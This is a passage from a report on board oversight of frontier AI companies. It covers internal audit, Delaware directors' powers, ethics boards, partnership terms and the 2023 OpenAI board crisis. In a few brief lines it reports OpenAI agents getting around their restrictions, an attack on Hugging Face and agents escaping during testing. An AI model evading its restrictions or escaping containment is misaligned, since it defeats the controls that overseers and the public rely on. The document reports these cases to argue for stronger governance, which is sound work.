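The other difference is how much harm a missed problem can do. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic failure, and that internal audit lowers it by 30%, the size of the association Ege found for misconduct. Over ten years, the chance falls from about 9.6% to 6.8%. That reduction would be well worth paying for, but no sensible board should accept the risk that remains. A bank that catches most frauds can absorb the losses from the rest, but a single failure at an AI company may do too much harm to absorb. The 30% is also a guess when applied to AI, since studies of fraud and profit can't show how well auditors prevent events that have hardly ever happened.

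Timing also matters more at AI companies. WorldCom counts as a success even though the false entries had been going on for more than a year when the auditors found them, but a correct report that late may be no use once a dangerous model is public. So auditors should spend more of their time on controls that have to work before a release, and less on reviewing past decisions.

They can also learn which controls fail without waiting for a catastrophe. OpenAI's staff saw agents getting around their restrictions weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and most companies will have smaller incidents of this kind. An auditor can keep asking why each one happened until they reach a cause the company can change, as Wells Fargo's auditors could have done with the bank's 5,300 dismissals.

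## What can a board do once it knows of a problem?

Once internal auditors have told directors which control failed and why, the directors can order someone to fix it, which the auditors can't do themselves. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law puts the company under the directors' direction, and an opinion published by the Delaware Courts quotes a precedent under which the board has "a large reservoir of authority". Directors therefore don't need a separate legal power for every step, although the company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can limit what they can do.

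Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess how directors use this authority if they act loyally and carefully. If a board studies the evidence and delays a profitable model, a shareholder who sues over the lost revenue will probably lose.

These are the main tools, from mildest to strongest, with rough estimates of how fast they work:

| Tool | Legal basis | Who must agree | Speed |
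|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | Section 220(d) | Any one director | Days, or months if the company refuses |
| Commission an investigation | Section 141(a), or 141(c) for a committee | A majority | Weeks to months |
| Set a risk limit | Section 141(a) | A majority | One meeting, after time to draft it |
| Change executives' pay | Section 141(a) and the executives' contracts | A majority of the board or its pay committee | Usually the next bonus or contract |
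| Create a committee | Section 141(c) | A majority | One meeting |
| Refuse a budget, deal or release | Section 141(a) and the company's rules on what needs board approval | Depends on those rules | Immediate, if nobody has signed or released anything |
| Replace the chief executive | Section 142 and the bylaws | Usually a majority | One meeting, then months to find a permanent successor |

### How a board reaches a decision

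Under Delaware's default rules, a board meeting is valid if a majority of the directors attend, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors must attend, and three of them can then pass a vote. The bylaws can lower the attendance requirement to one third, which would let two of the nine directors decide, or they can require a larger majority. Directors can attend by telephone, so a board can act within a day or two if its bylaws allow meetings on short notice.

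A board can also act without a meeting, but then every director must consent in writing. A chief executive who sits on the board could block an investigation of his own conduct by not signing. At a meeting he would have only one vote, unless the certificate of incorporation gives him more. The other directors should therefore find out in advance who can call a meeting.

### Documents and investigations

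A director who doubts a report can start investigating without the support of other directors. Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code gives every director the right to examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. In the earlier example of 3 worrying test runs out of 200, a single director could demand the records of all 200.

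John Schnatter, a former chief executive of the pizza chain Papa John's, used his inspection rights as a director to get documents about his own removal. They included directors' text messages and personal emails, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Grants Section 220 Demand By Director* (2019). The court called directors' inspection rights "virtually unfettered", as quoted in Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*. Schnatter sued in 2018 and won in January 2019, so a director whose company resists may wait months. Directors considering dismissing a chief executive should also assume that the executive may later read their messages about it.

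A board can't always learn from documents why people acted as they did, so it may need investigators who can interview staff. At WorldCom, such an investigation more than doubled the known total of false entries.

Directors should choose the investigators and set the scope themselves. Otherwise the executives can decide which dates and records the investigators may review, as OpenAI did with the outside researchers who examined its escaped agents. A large investigation is expensive and doesn't fix the problem by itself. If the model being investigated is already online, the board has to decide separately whether to restrict it in the meantime.

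### Limits, pay and committees

A risk limit takes little effort to adopt and makes later disputes easier to settle. In the invented audit, the chief audit executive could challenge the chief executive because the board had already set a limit. A useful limit covers something an auditor can measure and specifies who may change it. "Keep the risk of misuse low" does neither. But limits go out of date, and executives may come to treat everything below them as safe.

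Adjusting executives' pay works more slowly, and it can make the board's information worse. If executives lose part of their bonus for every serious incident they report, they have a reason to report fewer. The board can more safely base bonuses on facts that auditors check, such as the share of releases with completed tests or the number of overdue fixes. Even then, a bonus may be too small to matter. An executive with $500 million in company shares gains $5 million if an early release raises the share price by 1%, which could outweigh a lost bonus of $2 million.

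A committee gives a few directors time to follow one subject closely. It can consist of a single director, and the board can leave the chief executive off it and give it the power to stop a release. But the other directors may stop paying attention. Since the law lets them rely on the committee's reports, they have little legal reason to keep asking questions.

### Refusing a budget or a release

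Delaware law doesn't require a board to approve the release of an AI model. Directors decide only if they have reserved the decision for themselves, and the wording of the company's policy can determine the outcome. If eight directors split four to four, the model can't be released under a policy that requires the board's approval, but executives can release it under a policy that lets them proceed unless the board objects.

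A board that meets seven or eight times a year can't approve 40 releases one by one. It could reserve for itself the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, along with the first release of any model that reaches a dangerous level of ability.

Refusing to release a finished model leaves some danger, because someone can still steal it and staff can still run it inside the company. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a veto over releases wouldn't have stopped them.

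For these risks, the board has to act earlier, through the budget. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites an April 2024 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the cost would rise to $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few boards let executives spend that much without approval. Directors could approve the money in instalments and withhold the next one until the company has fixed its security problems. The company may have to pay for idle computers in the meantime, and a rival may get ahead.

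### Blocking a partnership

On a Monday in February 2025, Elon Musk, his AI company xAI and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. By Friday, OpenAI's board had unanimously rejected the offer, as Ghaffary and Metz (2025) report in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*. OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the proposal was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission", according to Arab News' *OpenAI board unanimously rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion proposal* (2025). A longer version of the story in The Hitavada, an Indian newspaper, adds that Musk had attached new conditions on the Wednesday, which the lawyer said made the offer "not a bid at all".

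This deal was easy to refuse because it came from a competitor who was already suing OpenAI, and Sam Altman had publicly turned it down, so the directors didn't have to overrule their own chief executive. They rejected it to protect OpenAI's mission and didn't cite a specific safety risk. No frontier AI developer's board appears to have publicly blocked a partnership on safety grounds, though some may have done so privately, since boards seldom announce the deals they turn down.

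Under Delaware law, a merger or the sale of substantially all of a company's assets needs approval from the board and usually from shareholders. The board must also approve the issue of new shares to an investor. An agreement to rent computing power, license a model or share research needs the board's approval only if the company's own rules require it, even though such an agreement can spread a dangerous model much further than the sale of a few shares.

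Some directors may have a financial interest in the partner. Section 144 offers several ways to protect a deal with the partner from a lawsuit over the conflict. One is for a majority of the directors without an interest to approve the deal, knowing the relevant facts. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two directors without one must approve or recommend it.

A company can easily refuse a contract before signing it. If the board learns of a problem only afterwards, the company has to break the contract, renegotiate it or wait for it to end. Directors may never get a vote on an automatic renewal, or on an option that the partner already holds.

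The company may also have come to depend on the partner. FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on the investors' cloud services. To varying degrees, the investors also got exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. Contract terms and technical obstacles can make it hard for a developer to switch to another cloud company. A board that discovers a safety problem three years into such a partnership can threaten to leave, but the partner may not believe the threat.

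A new partnership can also conflict with an existing one. OpenAI agreed to a deal with Amazon worth up to $50 billion while Microsoft still had exclusive rights that conflicted with it, according to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*. Directors therefore need to know what the company has already promised others before they vote on a new partnership.

**What the partner can do with the models.** The terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, when it owned about 27% of OpenAI, raise several questions that any board should ask about a partner:

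| Subject | Terms in October 2025 | What directors should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has rights through 2032, even to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Who decides which guardrails are appropriate? |
| Research methods and models meant only for internal use | Microsoft has rights until 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, if that is sooner | If we refuse to release a model, does the partner get it anyway? |
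| Weights and code | Microsoft keeps its rights to model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning models | Can the partner remove the safeguards, and how well does it guard its copy? |
| Building AGI | Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with others, subject to computing thresholds if it uses OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declares AGI | Could the partner use our work to build something we would consider too dangerous? |
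| Computing power | OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft loses its right of first refusal to supply computing power | Could we afford to leave? |

Under the terms on internal models, a board that tried to contain a dangerous model by refusing to release it might have kept it from the public but not from Microsoft.

OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will normally ship first on Microsoft's cloud, though OpenAI can now offer them on any other cloud. This makes OpenAI less dependent on one partner, but it could also put copies of its models in more places. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether Microsoft's research rights or the computing thresholds had changed, but directors can check the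 contract.

### Replacing the chief executive

In most companies, a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive at one meeting and appoint an interim successor. The company may owe the dismissed executive severance pay, and it risks losing staff, investors and customers who are loyal to that person.

A chief executive who is also a director stays on the board after losing the executive job. He can still vote and inspect records until he is removed as a director, which normally takes a majority of shareholders' votes. The legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough either. OpenAI's directors dismissed theirs in 2023, and he returned within days. A new chief executive will not necessarily fix the problem, because they face the same competitors and may inherit the same launch schedule.

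### Setting up an ethics board

Directors who want advice from outside management can set up an ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five design choices. Three real ethics boards show how much can depend on these choices.

An ethics board might advise the directors on research priorities, partnerships and fundraising. It might also review releases, help to assess risks, check how the company manages them, interpret the company's ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers. The company has to consult the board early enough for its advice to affect decisions. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon later set up a new council, which advises on a limited number of products.

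An internal ethics board consists of employees, who can get information more easily than outsiders. But executives or directors can disband the board, and members who object to a profitable project may damage their careers. An external ethics board is more independent and can bind the company by contract. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, has an elaborate external structure. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company hires the members.

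Under Delaware law, only directors can sit on a committee that uses the board's powers. Outside ethicists can advise such a committee but can't vote on its decisions. A company that wants to give them authority needs either a contract or, as section 141(a) allows, a provision in its certificate of incorporation that assigns them some of the board's powers.

Schuett and colleagues stress the choice of an AI ethics board's first members, and suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should often choose them. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council shows why. After Google announced its eight members in 2019, employees petitioned against two controversial appointments, and one member resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed it a week after announcing it. The council had planned only four meetings a year, so a week was too short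 to show whether its advice would be useful.

Members also need enough time. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, which might be enough to comment on principles but not to review the tests of a new model. Full-time members could do more, though few qualified people would be available. The company shouldn't be able to remove members for their decisions, so that they stay independent.

Small procedural rules can prevent an ethics board from acting. If a decision needs too many votes, the members may never reach one, and if only the company can call a meeting, they can't respond to an emergency.

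Members of an ethics board must also know whether their decisions bind the company. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board. It is a limited precedent for AI because Meta can restore or delete a post at little cost, while a veto over a model could cost a company billions. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist giving an ethics board so much power. Even a contract might not stop a company from ignoring the ethics board, because the worst legal consequence is paying for the breach. If the penalty is $50 million and the release is worth $1 billion, executives may decide to pay. The members could still publish their objection or resign, and employees might support them.

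An ethics board needs money that the company can't withdraw after an unwelcome decision. Meta funded its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance, and the board had an annual budget of $20 million. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended.

An ethics board also needs information, and it can easily end up depending on executives for it, as the directors do. Its external members rely on public sources and on what the company chooses to give them. The company may leave out bad news, send it late or bury it in a long document. If executives tell both the directors and the ethics board that a model passed its tests, the ethics board may judge the facts more wisely, but both groups still depend on the same source and can't consider anything it leaves out.

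Schuett and colleagues suggest that ethics boards cross-check several sources, and expect internal audit and outside assurance providers to supply the most objective information. The directors could let the ethics board read relevant audit reports and question the auditors. They would have to authorize this explicitly, since internal auditors are not allowed to share confidential findings freely.

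A company without internal audit should probably set up an internal audit function first. An ethics board could review the company's risk management instead, but Schuett and colleagues doubt that most members would have the expertise or the time. Ethics boards are more useful for questions that auditors can't settle by checking records, such as whether to sell a model to the military.

### What evidence each tool needs

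Internal auditors can supply most of the facts the directors need, but different decisions call for different facts:

| Decision | Useful audit evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask for documents | A list of the records that exist, and of those the auditors could not see |
| Commission an investigation | A gap between the records and what management told the board |
| Set a risk limit | Past test results and near misses, to show when the limit would have applied |
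| Change pay | A full year of verified test dates and completed fixes |
| Create a committee | Related problems in several audits that no existing committee follows |
| Refuse a budget or release | Unfixed problems, missing tests, and doubts about whether the tests measure the danger |
| Block a partnership | A list of every right the company has already granted, and a check of the partner's security |
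| Replace the chief executive | Dated records of what the chief executive knew and what he told the board |
| Set up or keep an ethics board | Whether the company consulted it in time and gave it complete information |

The board has to plan ahead to get some of this evidence. Auditors can't inspect a partner's security unless the contract lets them, so the directors should insist on such a clause before the company signs. For release decisions, Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones. If their predictions are poor, the directors know not to rely too heavily on a single reassuring score.

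Directors can act on weaker evidence when the action is cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model for a month would cost $100 million, and that releasing it with a certain flaw would cause $10 billion of harm. If a month is long enough to find and fix the flaw, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of the flaw is above 1% ($100 million ÷ $10 billion). Cancelling the model at a cost of $3 billion would make sense only if the chance were above 30%. More generally, a board should act when

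*p* > *C* ÷ *H*,

where *p* is the probability of the flaw, *C* is the cost of acting and *H* is the harm that acting would prevent.

The result depends on whose losses the directors count. If the company would bear $500 million of the $10 billion, a board that counted only the company's losses would not delay the model unless the chance of a flaw were above 20%.

The formula doesn't help much in deciding whether to replace a chief executive, because that decision depends on what he did as well as on how dangerous the model is. In the invented audit, the misleading spreadsheet was an honest mistake, and the chief executive was open about refusing to switch on the safeguards. Neither is a good reason to dismiss him. The directors would have a much stronger reason if the safeguards were still off a week after the board's order and the records showed that he knew this.

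## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive?

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove him, but more than 750 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

Much of what the public knows about these events comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Former directors and executives testified, and their messages became evidence. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). So the case didn't settle whether Altman had misled the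 board.

### Five days in November 2023

At the time, the board of a nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including its commercial arm. Nonprofits have no owners, so Microsoft and the other investors could not vote the directors out. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

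On 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors agreed to dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. In the announcement the next day, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no example. Brockman was to stop chairing the board but keep his executive job. He quit that afternoon, TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*.

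Over the weekend, the directors discussed Altman's possible return with him and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. They also talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea but said the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

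OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed with her.

On Sunday the directors publicly stood by their decision. According to Toner, Murati had not wanted to remain interim chief executive unless the board did more to justify the dismissal. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

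On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and Nadella offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). More than 750 employees signed a letter to the board threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft. Murati signed first, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed.

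On Tuesday, 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

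### What directors say they were not told

Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single incident. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company, according to live trial notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice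 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

Another complaint was that Altman had misled directors, or left them uninformed, about his ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund. Directors need to know about such stakes because a chief executive might favor a company in which he has an interest. Musk's lawyer pointed out in court that Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest.

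The most serious complaints concern safety reviews. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel separate from the board of directors, reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. She asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, but his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the review, as Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*.

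The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, and witnesses and lawyers still gave the court different accounts of what had happened. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. Sutskever, who had included the dispute in his evidence to the board, said he did not know whether the model had been reviewed.

McCauley learned about a different case by chance, when an employee asked her as she was leaving a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. This account comes from a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

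Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He described "misunderstandings", said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and criticised the way the board had removed him (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). When Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues who had accused Altman under oath of lying or misleading people, Altman said he disagreed with them. The *New Yorker* reports that in a tense call after his dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception and he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't remember this.

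### Where the board's evidence came from

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam". In 2023 he took his concerns to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a form that would disappear, because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". A second memo criticised Brockman.

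Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also relied on her for events he had not seen himself. For example, the memo included a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, which Murati had passed on from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check the claim with Lightcap or ask Kwon about the disputed safety review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

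The memo suggested that the directors talk to several other employees. Sutskever doesn't know whether they did and doesn't remember discussing it with them. He now calls secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He thinks the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

Directors who heard the same story from Sutskever and Murati did not have two independent sources, since he was often repeating what she had told him. This does not show that the accusations were false. Murati had direct knowledge of some events, including her own conversations with Altman and Kwon. In September 2022 she had written down complaints about Altman's management and apparently shared them with him.

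Murati and Sutskever also had reasons to want changes in the company's leadership. Murati said Altman had undermined her in her job, and Sutskever said Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. The board then made Murati chief executive, though she testified that she had wanted Altman to keep the job and that her criticism was "completely management related".

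After the directors acted, they needed Murati to explain their decision to the staff. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her complaints had contributed to it. She "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, without realising "that she was the wind". Murati's explanation is that the board had not followed a process people could trust. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart.

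### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It looked at the problems the old board had heard about and at others that the firm found.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the board had described its reasons accurately in its announcement. The board had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

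WilmerHale criticised the directors for removing Altman quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting him respond to their concerns. The firm concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal wasn't warranted. That is a stronger claim, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct doesn't require it to.

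Although the finding was that this was a dispute about trust and not safety, some of the distrust was about safety reviews. A director could consider GPT-4 Turbo safe and still object if the chief executive had lied about whether it needed a review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, similarly testified at the trial that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and he assumed their version of the facts was true.

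OpenAI never published a full report. *The New Yorker* found that many current and former employees were shocked at how little the company had disclosed. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the magazine's article, WilmerHale wrote no report and gave oral briefings only to Taylor and Summers. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Zilis also complained that the public had not learned what really happened.

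Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Outsiders can't judge it either, because the summary doesn't mention GPT-4 Turbo, India or the startup fund, and so doesn't show whether WilmerHale checked the records on any of them.

After the review, Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined. OpenAI also tightened its policy on conflicts of interest, created new board committees and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Its list of improvements did not include an internal audit function.

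### Would internal audit have changed the outcome?

OpenAI did not appear to have an internal audit team in 2023, according to Schuett, so any answer is an inference from the testimony and from how internal auditors normally work. An auditor could have resolved some of the complaints much better than others:

| Complaint | What an auditor could have checked | How clear the answer would have been |
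|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | Whether any rule required executives to tell the board about a release | Clear |
| The startup fund | Who owned the fund, and what Altman had disclosed | Clear |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The safety board's records and Kwon's advice | Clear on whether the review took place, less clear on whether Altman lied or misunderstood Kwon |
| The release in India | The date of the release, the date of any review, and the board's papers | Clear, unless someone had told the directors orally |
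| Setting executives against one another | Interviews and messages | Unclear, with no agreed standard to judge by |

The directors would then have had documented findings instead of screenshots in a disappearing email. Auditors discuss their findings with management before reporting them, so Altman would have had a chance to respond, which WilmerHale found he had lacked. If there really were misunderstandings, that discussion might have cleared them up.

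An auditor could also have kept a record of warnings. ChatGPT came out almost a year before the dismissal. Suppose an auditor had reported in early 2023 that executives were launching major products without telling the board, and the directors had ordered Altman to give them two weeks' notice of each launch. If he had complied, one cause of the distrust would have disappeared. If he had ignored the order, the directors could have pointed to a dated instruction that he had broken, which is much easier to explain to employees than a lack of candor. They could also have tried milder measures before dismissing him.

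A neutral source would also have helped. Murati and Sutskever had personal conflicts with Altman, and both later signed the letter. A chief audit executive who reported to the board would have had less of a stake in who ran the company. The directors could have authorised her to give the staff a short, factual account of her findings.

But it would have been hard to audit Altman discreetly. He might have heard within hours about a request for Kwon's advice or the fund's papers, and Sutskever feared what Altman would do if he found out. An auditor who depended on Altman for day-to-day support might have been reluctant to start. The board would have needed to protect her before the dispute began, and the directors probably wouldn't have done so because they were inexperienced.

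Even excellent evidence might not have kept Altman out. Sutskever had written the memo and Murati had supplied much of its material, so few people at OpenAI knew the case against Altman better than they did. Both later supported his return. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He now values firsthand knowledge more, but he said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the disputed safety review.

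Employees who had shares in OpenAI stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Sutskever said in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion. He testified that he had not worried about his shares on the weekend after the dismissal, but other employees may have worried about theirs. Some were also loyal to Altman or wanted to keep working with their colleagues. An audit report might have persuaded some of them that the directors had good reasons for dismissing Altman, but it would not have protected their shares.

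Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable because it let 750 people keep working together under Altman at a different employer, instead of having to look for new jobs. If the directors had held firm, they might still have failed to take control of the technology away from him, because he would have rebuilt the team at a company they had no power over. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement and wanted to stabilise OpenAI, but whatever the offer's purpose, it weakened the board.

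The directors could have reduced this pressure only by preparing for it. They could have found a successor willing to defend the decision in public, asked how Microsoft would react, and agreed on an explanation for the staff. These are the board's jobs, but an internal auditor could have reviewed its succession plan months earlier and warned that a dismissal might cause a mass departure. Altman has said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure (California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*).

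Internal audit would have been most likely to change the outcome before November 2023, while the directors could still make small demands that nobody would resign over. Once Microsoft had made its offer, Altman would probably have returned whatever an auditor had found. The directors might also have decided that they had no good reason to dismiss him if the records had shown that GPT-4 Turbo passed its review and that Kwon's advice was ambiguous.

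## Who can overrule the board at leading AI companies?

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but whoever elects the directors can usually replace them. Suppose a chief executive's shares carry 60% of the votes. If the directors dismiss him, he can vote them out and elect new ones who will rehire him. Delaware law lets him replace them in writing, without a shareholders' meeting, unless the company's certificate of incorporation forbids it. He will rarely need to, because directors who know he can replace them will hesitate to oppose him.

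Founders can sell most of a company and still control it if their shares carry extra votes. Of the 31 tech companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes, but neither is chief executive.

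| Company | Who appoints the directors | Does the chief executive control the votes? | Board committee for AI safety | Who decides on releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | No | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The chief executive or someone he designates, but the committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three | Not alone, since he shares 50.1% with six other founders | Safety and risk committee | Unclear from the prospectus, probably executives |
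| Alphabet | Shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | No | No clear commitment in its 2025 safety framework | Executives, with internal safety councils |
| Meta | Shareholders, in practice Zuckerberg | Yes | No clear commitment in its 2025 safety framework | Executives |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, in practice Musk | Yes | None planned when it listed its shares | Executives, as far as outsiders can tell |

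If an internal auditor at Alphabet reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has hidden a problem, the directors can act on the report as long as Larry Page and Sergey Brin don't object. At Meta or SpaceX, the chief executive could replace the directors who received such a report.

### OpenAI: a foundation above the company

OpenAI's commercial business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the company, but special shares let the foundation's board choose all of its directors. Neither Altman nor Microsoft can appoint any of them. The foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

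The main terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the attorney general would not oppose its restructuring that October. The company needs the foundation's approval to sell itself, change its mission or create other shares that can elect directors. Before the foundation agrees to a change of control, it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice, and he can hire experts to study the plan at the foundation's expense. The memorandum describes the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them, so it is unclear whether anyone else can remove them.

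The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. On safety and security, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee (KPBS, 2025).

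However, management makes the first decision on a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. The committee can then review the decision. The memorandum promises the committee "an effective approval right", which sounds as if the committee has to agree before a release. The difference matters because the committee would hear about every dangerous model if its approval were required, but if it can only block a release, it has to find out about the danger in time.

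Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, noted in September that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. The framework therefore did not mention that the committee now belonged to the foundation or could halt a release. OpenAI had also not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" question. If the term covers only releases, the committee's approval right would not have helped with the agents that escaped during testing.

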